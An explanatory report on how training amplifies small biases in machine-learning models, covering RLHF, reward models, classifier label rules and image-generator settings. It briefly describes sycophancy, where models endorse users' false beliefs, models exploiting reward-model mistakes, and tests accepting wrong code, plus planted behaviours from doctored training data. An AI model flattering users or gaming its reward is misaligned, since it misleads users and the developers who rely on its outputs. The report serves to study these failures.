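# How machine learning amplifies small biases, and why the resulting errors are hard to detect and correct

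## What a small bias is and where it enters training

Machine-learning systems learn from examples and rewards, and a slight skew in either can become a firm habit of the finished system. In November 2025 OpenAI found that its chatbot ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch of the model GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave high scores to metaphors about creatures.

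In this report, a bias is any systematic way in which data, a reward or a model's behaviour departs from what the developers intended. Some biases are social. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites experiments in which several widely used models were more likely to give lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English who had said the same thing. Others are habits of style, such as the goblins or a leaning towards long answers. Others are wrong incentives, such as a reward that favours agreement with the user over accuracy, which produces what researchers call sycophancy. A training algorithm handles all of these alike, as features of text that turn up somewhat more often, or score somewhat higher, than they should.

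Bias is consistent error, unlike variance, which is random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard statistical formula, in which error equals bias squared plus variance, and applies it to a fixed model by asking it the same question at least 30 times. The error is mostly bias if nearly all the answers land on the same wrong option, and mostly variance if they scatter over the options. Separating the two requires a target to compare the answers with, and for tone or style somebody has to specify that target. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, so a good deal of what goes wrong with AI models is not bias.

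Low ability is different from bias. A model that gets the date of a battle wrong however the question is phrased lacks the fact. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calls such cases competency failures and distinguishes them from sycophantic ones, where the model endorses a false belief signalled in the user's message. The two can be told apart by changing only a part of the prompt that should not affect the answer. If a model gives the right date to a neutral question and the wrong one to a user who has already guessed wrong, the guess caused the error. The distinction is not always clear, because ignorance can also produce the same wrong answer every time, and a bias-variance decomposition counts that as bias.

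A planted behaviour may look just like an unintended bias in the finished model, but an attacker who adds doctored examples to a training set knows what the model will do and what triggers it. Nobody knows this about an unintended bias, so anyone looking for it has no description to work from. Researchers often study bias by planting one themselves, which lets them check their methods against a known answer but makes the study somewhat less realistic.

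### The training pipeline

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, go through several stages of training, and a skew can get in at each.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published all of the training data, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion more from a mix chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The resulting model continues text but does not yet answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

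Pretraining text carries the skews of the people who wrote it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues recount that, years before the public used chatbots, researchers found that word statistics in large text collections reproduced the implicit associations about social groups that psychologists had measured in people. Developers can add their own skews when they choose which documents to repeat. The Olmo team repeated documents that it rated as higher in quality, and any feature that raises such a rating without improving quality also becomes more frequent in the training data.

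The later stages together make up post-training. It helps to think of the model at each stage as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. A stage's base policy is the policy before that stage begins.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from prompts paired with good responses. The SFT dataset for OLMo 2 has about 939,000 prompts, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Nobody reads through that many examples, and often no person wrote them. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, started from roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Lambert contrasts it with Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 with about a million examples, most of them from other models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. If the model that writes the examples has a verbal tic,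 the tic appears in the training set as part of a good answer.

For qualities such as helpfulness or tone, people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Each example in preference data therefore contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. The bias in this data depends on who labels it. Lambert lists several known biases, including judging a response by its opening words and preferring length, certain formatting and agreement. He adds that the preference for agreement reflects something in people that labelling instructions seldom mention. Developers can use a model to label the data instead, which Lambert estimates costs less than a cent per judgement, compared with a dollar or more for a person, but this replaces human biases with the model's own. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite work in which language models rated their own writing above that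 of other models even where human judges saw no difference in quality.

Preference labels then train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two responses, *r* is the score, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns any number into a probability. The probability that a labeller prefers the first response depends only on how far its score exceeds the second's, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

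*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes this step as encoding "human values" into the rewards, and the quotation marks are in the original. The formula does not include the reason for a choice. If the longer answer in most pairs is also the more thorough one, a reward model can predict most of the labels from length alone, and the training objective does not penalise this shortcut while the predictions are correct. A reward model can learn to reward any feature that correlates with quality in the data in the same way.

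Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to work. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. With human labels behind the scores, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira and colleagues write its objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

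The first term is the average score of the new policy π. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. Developers include the penalty because a model trained only to maximise the score learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A larger β weakens the penalty and so increases optimisation pressure. Notation varies, and Lambert puts β in front of the penalty, so in his book a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty also introduces its own skew, because it uses the base policy as the standard of normal behaviour and so does not penalise the model for keeping a bad habit from an earlier stage.

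Some reinforcement learning replaces the learned reward with a fixed rule, which in mathematics or programming can check whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The labeller's taste no longer affects the reward, but the reward can still be wrong, since a set of tests may accept code that the people who wrote the tests would have rejected had they looked at it. Shapira and colleagues class a bias in such a reward as a failure of specification.

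Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The policy can therefore learn from any difference between the two responses. Lambert shows how developers can build such pairs automatically. A developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, asks again without that condition, and marks the first poem as chosen. The pair is meant to teach the model to follow the condition, but Lambert remarks that the second poem was also worse as a poem, so the pair also teaches a preference for quality, and perhaps for other things that nobody has noticed. Response length is a familiar example of a difference the model can learn, and Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of responses in their preference data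 for the chat version of Olmo 3 to encourage concise answers.

Best-of-N draws N responses from the base policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest reward, without any training. If the reward model overrates some feature, responses with that feature are selected too often. If developers then fine-tune a model on the selected responses, a method known as rejection sampling, the reward model's bias enters the training data.

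In practice, developers run several of these steps in sequence. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the chat version of Olmo 3 goes through three stages of base training, two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes first train a set of specialist models, nine in one case and more than ten in others, and then use them all to teach a single final model. A skew from one stage therefore becomes part of the next stage's starting point or data.

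Models can also develop biases of their own. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite selection experiments in which language models came to prefer some social groups over others. The groups were new to the models, and the experimenters had controlled the candidates' actual quality, so neither prejudice in the training text nor a real difference between the groups can explain the preferences.

### Why random errors cancel and systematic ones add up

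Modern datasets are huge, so small random faults largely average out. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, and a labeller picks each with probability 0.50. Labellers sometimes misread or click the wrong button, but if these slips are independent and favour neither answer, the share of labels each answer gets approaches 0.50 as more labels are collected.

Now suppose one label in five comes from people whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the warmer of the two answers. The overall probability of picking the warmer answer rises to 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53. These figures come from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which hypothesises that prolonged strain at work shifts what labellers reward. The figures are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for any shared leaning of that size. The table shows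 how many more votes the warmer answer gets than its rival.

| Labels collected | Expected surplus from the skew | Typical surplus, either way, from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 1,000 |

The skew is lost in the noise with a hundred labels but is sixty times as large as the noise with a million, because the surplus from the skew grows in proportion to the number of labels while the surplus from chance grows only with its square root. Collecting more labels of the same kind therefore makes the reward model more likely to learn the mistake. To fit a probability of exactly 0.53 that the warmer answer is preferred, a Bradley-Terry reward model has to score that answer higher by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. This difference is tiny for one pair of answers, but it becomes a steady incentive if it recurs across every prompt of a certain type.

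The skew in this example remains even though the labellers work independently. Random errors also average out more slowly when labellers share an employer, a schedule and a set of instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers. No one has directly measured that correlation among people who label preference data, so the true loss of information could be much smaller, or larger.

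### Four separate claims

The argument that small biases turn into large and stubborn errors combines four claims:

1. Optimisation enlarges small skews. The trained model shows a bias more strongly than its training data, its reward signal or its starting model did, which is what amplification means.
2. The sources are diffuse. The influence is spread thinly over many training examples, and none of them shows it when read alone.
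3. Tests of the finished model miss the bias.
4. Repairs after training are partial. They weaken the bias or hide it in some settings, and some of it remains.

When all four hold for the same bias, the developer has a serious problem, but each can fail independently. Training might leave a bias at its original size or shrink it. An amplified bias might come from a single source, such as a bad dataset that the developer could delete. OpenAI traced much of the goblin habit to a single reward. A bias with many small sources might produce behaviour so obvious that the first users report it. And a bias that passed every test might still disappear after a short round of retraining once somebody has identified it.

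## How a model exaggerates a skew in its training set

A model can amplify a bias without any reward, through ordinary training on examples and a rule that turns its probabilities into answers.

### Always picking the likeliest answer

Suppose a model has to label the cook in a photograph as a woman or a man, and 60% of the cooks in its training set are women. Most photographs show the person clearly, but some show only a pair of hands and a pan. For those, the model can use only the overall share, so it gives "woman" a probability of 60%. If it always outputs the most likely label, it labels all of these ambiguous photographs "woman", turning a 60/40 split in the training data into 100/0 in its output.

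The effect on the whole set depends on how common ambiguous photographs are. Suppose the model labels the 80% that are clear correctly and labels the 20% that are ambiguous "woman". The share labelled "woman" is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68, so 60% in the data becomes 68% in the predictions. In general, if the majority's share is *s* and a fraction *u* of the inputs is ambiguous, the predicted share exceeds the true one by *u*(1 − *s*).

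A model that draws its answers at random, in proportion to its probabilities, avoids this. It labels about 60% of the ambiguous photographs "woman", and the overall share stays at about 60%. The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the cases given a probability of 60% turn out that way. Calibrated probabilities average out to the true frequency, so sampling from them reproduces the share in the data, apart from random variation.

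However, sampling is right on only 52% of the ambiguous photographs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while answering "woman" every time is right on 60%. A developer who wants the most accurate labels therefore has a good reason to answer "woman" every time, even though this amplifies the skew.

Language models often work somewhere between the two rules. Developers can set a temperature *T*, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, a 60/40 choice between two words stays 60/40. At 0.5 it becomes about 69/31, and as the temperature approaches zero the model always picks the more likely word.

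Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how large the effect is for the most accurate classifier possible. They assume two classes whose features are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The larger class makes up a share *p*\* of the data, and *D* is the distance between the two class averages, measured relative to the spread. The predicted share of the larger class then exceeds its true share by

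$$B = 1 - p^* - (1-p^*)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta + \tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p^*\,\Phi\!\left(\beta - \tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are equally common, *B* is zero. If the larger class makes up three quarters of the data and *D* is only 1/2, the classes overlap so much that the classifier puts about 99% of cases in the larger one. Since this classifier is already the most accurate one, any change that removes the excess also makes it less accurate. Real data behaved roughly as the formula predicts. In a dataset on drug consumption, where the larger class made up 78% of cases, a classifier of this type overpredicted that class by about 12 percentage points.

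### Measuring amplification

The simplest measure of amplification is the disparity in the model's output minus the disparity in the data. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to models that score written answers in a science test. They define the disparity as the gap in the rate of high scores between students who are learning English and other students. Suppose that human raters give high scores to 10% of the English learners and 30% of the other students, while the model gives high scores to 6% of the English learners and 32% of the others. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 26, so the amplification is 6 points. A negative result would mean that the model had reduced the disparity.

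The same number can also be written in terms of the model's mistakes:

$$\text{BiasAmp} = [\text{FP}_{\text{other}} - \text{FP}_{\text{learner}}] + [\text{FN}_{\text{learner}} - \text{FN}_{\text{other}}]$$

FP is the share of a group's answers that the model wrongly marks as high-scoring, and FN is the share that deserved a high score but did not get one. The model therefore amplifies the gap between two groups only if its errors affect them unevenly, since random mistakes that affect both groups alike leave the gap unchanged.

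Much of the research on the subject goes back to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained one model to recognise activities in photographs and another to recognise objects, and both also predicted the gender of the person shown. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking photographs in the training set, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. The lean towards one gender grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points across all activities and 3.6 across all objects, though only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. Activities in which one gender already had a share of over 70% showed more amplification, 7.2 points on average.

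The likeliest-label rule fits these results fairly well. The models output the highest-scoring combination of labels, and the activity model correctly identified both the activity and who or what was involved only about 24% of the time, so its confidence must have been low for many photographs. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, tested this by measuring the bias twice on the same collection of activities. The amplification was 9.7 points in the model's top answers but only 3.2 in the underlying probabilities. After they adjusted the probabilities to remove almost all the amplification there, 6.7 points remained in the top answers. Roughly two thirds of the amplification therefore came from forcing the model to give one answer. The rest was already in the probabilities, and would not have been there if they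 had been calibrated. Jia and colleagues suspected overfitting, because the probabilities became more extreme as the model overfitted, but they left the cause open.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found an even simpler cause of the amplification in the object results. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they adjusted the cut-off for the label "man" so that the model applied it at the true rate, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

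"Directional Bias Amplification" also found faults in the 2017 measure. The measure associated ovens with men because men appeared in 56% of the photographs with ovens. But the whole collection had about two and a half times as many men as women, so men were underrepresented in the oven photographs. When the model exaggerated this by predicting even fewer men with ovens, the measure recorded a fall in bias.

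Their replacement measure corrects for such differences and separates two directions. One is the effect of a person's group on the predicted task (*A* → *T*), and the other is the effect of the task on the predicted group (*T* → *A*):

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\to} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t}\big[\,y_{at}\,\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\,\Delta_{at}\big]$$

For the first direction, Δ is the rate at which the model predicts task *t* for people in group *a*, minus the true rate. For the second, it is the rate at which the model predicts group *a* when task *t* is present, minus the true rate. If the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, *y* is 1, and otherwise it is 0, so that pushing an association further in its existing direction always counts as positive.

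The two directions can require different repairs. Zhao and colleagues reported that their model exaggerated the link between men and keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky showed that the model predicted too many men in photographs with keyboards (78%, against a true 70%) but too few keyboards in photographs of men, so the part that needed fixing was the gender predictor. They also recommend reporting error bars, because equally accurate models can differ considerably in amplification when only the random starting point of training changes. Later measures keep the distinction between the two directions. *DPA* (2024), for instance, compares how well a second model can predict the task from the group using the true labels with how well it can do so using the original model's predictions.

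### Features that are easy to recognise

Whether an input is ambiguous depends partly on what the model has learned to recognise. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built a task that let them control this. They divided the categories of a standard image collection at random into two classes, and created two groups by inverting some of the images. In a typical run, they inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% of those in the other. Inversion is unrelated to what an image shows, but a network can detect it almost perfectly, so it offers an easy way to guess the class fairly well.

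Amplification was strongest early in training. The networks soon did well on images whose class was the usual one for their group, and badly on the rest, which suggests that they were sorting mainly by inversion. As they got better at recognising the objects, amplification fell, although it crept up again near the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict inversion and the objects defined the groups, early training dampened the bias instead.

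A further experiment blended two pictures into one, with one picture determining the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The networks reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was much clearer than the class picture. Amplification therefore occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class.

Other factors had less straightforward effects:

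- **Model capacity.** Amplification was high in small or heavily regularised networks, lowest somewhere in the middle, and higher again in large ones. (Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model's weights small.) Hall and colleagues think that small networks can only use the easy feature, while large ones use it in addition to the right one to make their predictions more confident. The penalty that gave the least amplification was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy.
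- **Training-set size.** Beyond a certain size, more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little of it, probably because the networks had not picked up the real skew in the first place.
- **Overconfidence.** Among the larger networks, the more overconfident ones amplified more. Among the smaller ones the relation ran the other way, so overconfidence alone is a poor predictor.

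These results come from two-way classification of small images, and Hall and colleagues list language modelling among the settings that still need study. The science-test answers offer a partial parallel in text. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could often tell English learners' answers from other students' answers with the same score. High-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of the data, so mistakes on them hardly affected the average error that training minimises. A scoring model can therefore learn to treat the other students' phrasing as a sign of knowledge. Wording is much easier to detect than a correct understanding of science, and Hall's networks amplified the skew in their training data when there was a similar difference in difficulty.

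Leino and colleagues describe another way a model can come to predict one class too often, even when the classes are equally common. Suppose many weak clues point towards one class and few towards the other. With limited data, a classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, gives the weak clues too much weight, and together they tip doubtful cases towards the first class. This over-prediction shrinks as the training set grows, and developers can remove it without losing accuracy, unlike the over-prediction that comes from picking the most likely label.

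### A theory of model size and training time

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived mathematically how model size and training time affect amplification, but they define it differently. Zhao and Hall measured how often a model gives each answer. Subramonian and colleagues measure how large its errors are for each group. They first imagine training a separate model on each group, which shows how much harder one group is than the other. They then train a single model on both groups and compare the gaps:

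$$\text{ADD} = \frac{\left|\,\mathbb{E}R_2(\hat f) - \mathbb{E}R_1(\hat f)\,\right|}{\left|\,\mathbb{E}R_2(\hat f_2) - \mathbb{E}R_1(\hat f_1)\,\right|}$$

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the errors on the two groups, *f̂* is the joint model, and *f̂*₁ and *f̂*₂ are the separate ones. A ratio above 1 means that training on the groups together has widened the gap.

The theory needs strong assumptions. The features are normally distributed, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The model is also linear and is trained by ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large weights. A random projection of the features stands in for the width of a neural network. The numbers of examples, features and parameters all grow towards infinity in fixed proportions.

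Under these assumptions, a model with a strong penalty or very little training has a ratio of about 1. As the penalty weakens or training continues, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplify the gap, while models with fewer generally dampen it. When the numbers of parameters and examples are close, the gap first shrinks and then grows, so there may be a best time to stop training or a best strength for the penalty. Balancing the dataset doesn't guarantee that a model won't amplify the gap, because amplification can appear even when the groups are equally large and no misleading correlation links group to answer.

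Simulations on artificial data matched the formulas closely. It is much less clear what the formulas imply for a language model, whose layers are not linear. Subramonian and colleagues note that the simplified model often cannot learn even one standard nonlinear unit, and that nonlinear networks may amplify bias in other ways. The result is best read as showing that a good stopping point can exist, though a developer would still have to find it by measuring.

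### Sampling settings in image generators

After training, the way a developer draws outputs from a model can still change how biased those outputs are. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, studied this in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They kept each trained model fixed and varied only the settings of this process.

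One setting is the guidance scale *w*, which controls how closely the image follows the requested label. At each step the model computes a direction *s* in which to change the image, once with the label *y* and once without it (∅), and combines them:

$$\tilde{s} = s(x;y) + w\,\big[s(x;y) - s(x;\varnothing)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between images with this label and images in general. If most of the training images labelled "old" show men, male features are part of that difference, and a larger *w* exaggerates them along with the grey hair. Roos and colleagues found that the same model produced images that were less biased than the training data at low guidance and with few steps, but more biased at high guidance.

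Using more steps to generate an image also increased the bias. When Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was prompted for a portrait photo of a lawyer, more steps raised the share of images showing men from 94.9% to 98.7%, which cut the share of women by nearly three quarters. Image quality soon stopped improving, but the bias kept rising. In Roos and colleagues' tests on coloured digits, adding more fresh noise during generation was associated with more bias, although they had expected it to produce more of the rare images.

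These results make it hard to assign a single bias to a trained generator. Roos and colleagues suggest that a very large number of steps comes closest to showing what the model has learned, but users see whatever the chosen settings produce. A published amplification figure is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used to measure it.

### Choosing the right baseline

Some measured amplification may come from comparing the model with the wrong part of its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined how Stable Diffusion depicts 62 occupations. Women appeared in 25% of its training images of engineers but only 10% of the images of engineers it generated. However, people often mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender,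 against 30% for male mechanics. The study's prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", contained no gender words. Among training images of engineers whose captions also had no gender words, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all occupations and made the captions and the prompts progressively more alike. They measured bias as the distance from an even split between women and men.

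| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when both restrictions apply. The last row slightly understates what remains, because many training captions state the gender and so specify what to draw. Among captions that don't state it, the figure is 2.05. The remaining amplification also depends on the wording of the prompt. For "A portrait photo of", it was still 8.72 points after both restrictions. Some of the amplification is therefore unexplained and may be real.

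The objection is about the source of the extra skew. Someone who types a short prompt still gets a far smaller share of women among the engineers than the training set contains. But if the cause is a mismatch between captions and prompts, developers should look at how the captions are written. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting them to resemble real prompts.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, give further evidence that such models follow their data closely. They used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million depictions of people in a public training set. A linear formula based on how often gender and other categories occurred together predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This does not settle whether the models amplify bias, because a linear formula would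 perfectly predict the bias even of a model that doubled every skew in its data.

With text, the choice of baseline can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in the pronoun in sentences about occupations, and compared the same outputs with several baselines. The measured amplification was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she". Against Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, it was 0.037, with a margin of error almost as large. Against American labour statistics it was −0.125, so the model appeared to dampen the bias.

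According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, studies typically find that language models' outputs exaggerate biases relative to both the training data and the people who produced it. These are separate comparisons, and the second is often easier to make because many developers do not publish their training data. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared models with real-world data. Depending on the model, 15–44% of the effects were stronger than in reality, while 7–44% of those that put a group at a disadvantage ran in the opposite direction. A reversal cannot come from exaggerating a real-world pattern, although the model may have learned it from text that misrepresents the world.

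### When amplification does not occur

A classifier that is always right cannot amplify bias, because its predictions have the same proportions as the true labels. There is also nothing to amplify if the data is unbiased or already completely biased. Hall and colleagues found no amplification at either extreme in their simpler image dataset. In the harder one, when the data was completely biased, the predictions were less biased than the data, probably because the networks sometimes failed to detect that an image was inverted.

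Noise can also lead a model to dampen a bias, at least when bias means unequal errors. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones the wrong label. Separate networks trained on each colour had very different error rates, because far more of the green digits were mislabelled. A single network trained on both colours did about equally well on each, because what it learned from the red digits also helped with the green ones.

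A model may also fail to choose the most common label even where the likeliest-label rule predicts that it will. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into languages where many words for people have a grammatical gender. The more frequent gender for each word in the training data did not predict which gender the systems chose for that word, although the data's overall masculine skew clearly influenced their choices. The systems had learned something broader than how often each word appeared in each gender.

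A model that does not amplify can still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk". Yet at all realistic cut-offs, the share of people who did not reoffend but were classed as high risk differed greatly between the two racial groups compared.

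## How optimising a reward enlarges a bias

A classifier amplifies a skew largely because a rule turns its probabilities into single answers, whereas reinforcement learning changes the probabilities themselves. It makes higher-scoring responses more likely, and under strong optimisation a response that scores only slightly higher than the alternatives can become far more frequent than they are.

### The policy that training aims for

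RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is 1/β times the divergence from the base policy. If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, this problem would have an exact solution. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so the marginal value of extra probability has to be the same for every response *y*:

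$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right] = \text{constant}$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation and sums up the result as the base policy with an exponential tilt towards reward. Shapira and colleagues also prove that any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly 1/β times its divergence from π\*, so training that improves the objective always moves towards π\*.

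If the reward model gives a constant bonus *d* to every response with some feature, such as a flattering first sentence, and responses with and without the feature otherwise score alike, then the ideal solution multiplies the base policy's odds of the feature by *e*^(β*d*). The odds are the probability that a response has the feature divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| β*d* | Odds multiplied by | Feature starts at 2% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% |
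|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% | 40% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 29% | 83% | 95% |
| 5 | 148 | 75% | 97% | 99% |

A habit that appears in one in fifty of the base policy's responses can therefore end up in three out of four after optimisation. This can happen even when the reward gives the habit only a small bonus, because the effect depends only on the bonus multiplied by the optimisation pressure.

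β always multiplies the reward here, but many papers use β for the weight of the penalty. A penalty weight of 0.1 in those papers corresponds to a β of 10 here.

In practice the multiplier β is often large. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual penalty weights for RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes β between 10 and 100. They show that if a share *p* of raters prefers one of two responses, the ideal policy gives that response a probability proportional to its base probability times *p*^β. With equal base probabilities and a β of 10, an 80/20 split among raters becomes response probabilities of 99.9999% and 0.0001%.

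The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of raters who pick the warmer of two equally good answers 53% of the time, which gives warmth a reward bonus of about 0.12. At a β of 10, the bonus multiplies the odds of a warm answer by 3.3, which raises the share of warm answers from 2% to about 6%. At a β of 100, it multiplies the odds by about 165,000, and nearly every answer is warm.

The policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*), so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies. A developer who knows only how often a reward model picks the right answer does not know how strongly optimising its reward will change the policy.

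Exaggerating the majority view is sometimes useful. In HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement seems to be random error. Where it is, favouring the majority's choice works like a vote and removes noise. But optimisation treats a leaning that raters share the same way as a shared judgement about quality.

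### The base policy's own skew

Because the solution multiplies two quantities, a feature that the base policy never shows stays at zero whatever its reward. A feature that the base policy nearly always shows is also hard to make less frequent. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse, and reports it in experiments with the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Suppose the base policy gives one answer 99% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer the other. With β at 1, the ideal policy gives the answer most raters prefer only 1.5% of the time, compared with 37% when β is 10.

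Developers therefore have to choose between a strong penalty, which preserves any skew in the base policy, and a weak one, which enlarges any skew in the reward.

With no penalty at all, the base policy's skew can grow even when the reward is neutral. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a simple policy that chooses among a few outcomes and learns by gradient steps. For each outcome *i*, let *p* be its current probability and *a* its advantage, meaning how much its reward exceeds the current average. Then

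$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j$$

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another equally correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The more common answer becomes more likely relative to the other only because the model produces it more often and so reinforces it more often. The ideal penalised solution would keep their ratio at three to two.

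The objective can also cause a loss of variety, separately from these training dynamics. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that, under common settings such as a weak penalty, the optimal policy tends to concentrate its probability. In those settings, a better optimiser would only reach that policy sooner.

In practice, training only approximates π\*, because the policy is a network with limited capacity and developers stop training after a fixed budget or when quality starts to fall. When the penalty is very weak, π\* can be so extreme that the final model depends more on when training stops than on β. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change fairly reliably, but predicts its size much less reliably.

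### Which behaviours grow

A constant bonus is a special case. Real rewards vary from response to response, and a behaviour may be common among both good and bad ones. Shapira and colleagues derive a general rule for how optimisation changes any behaviour. Let *g*(*x*,*y*) measure the behaviour in a response, for instance 1 if the response endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Under the ideal solution, its average changes by

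$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

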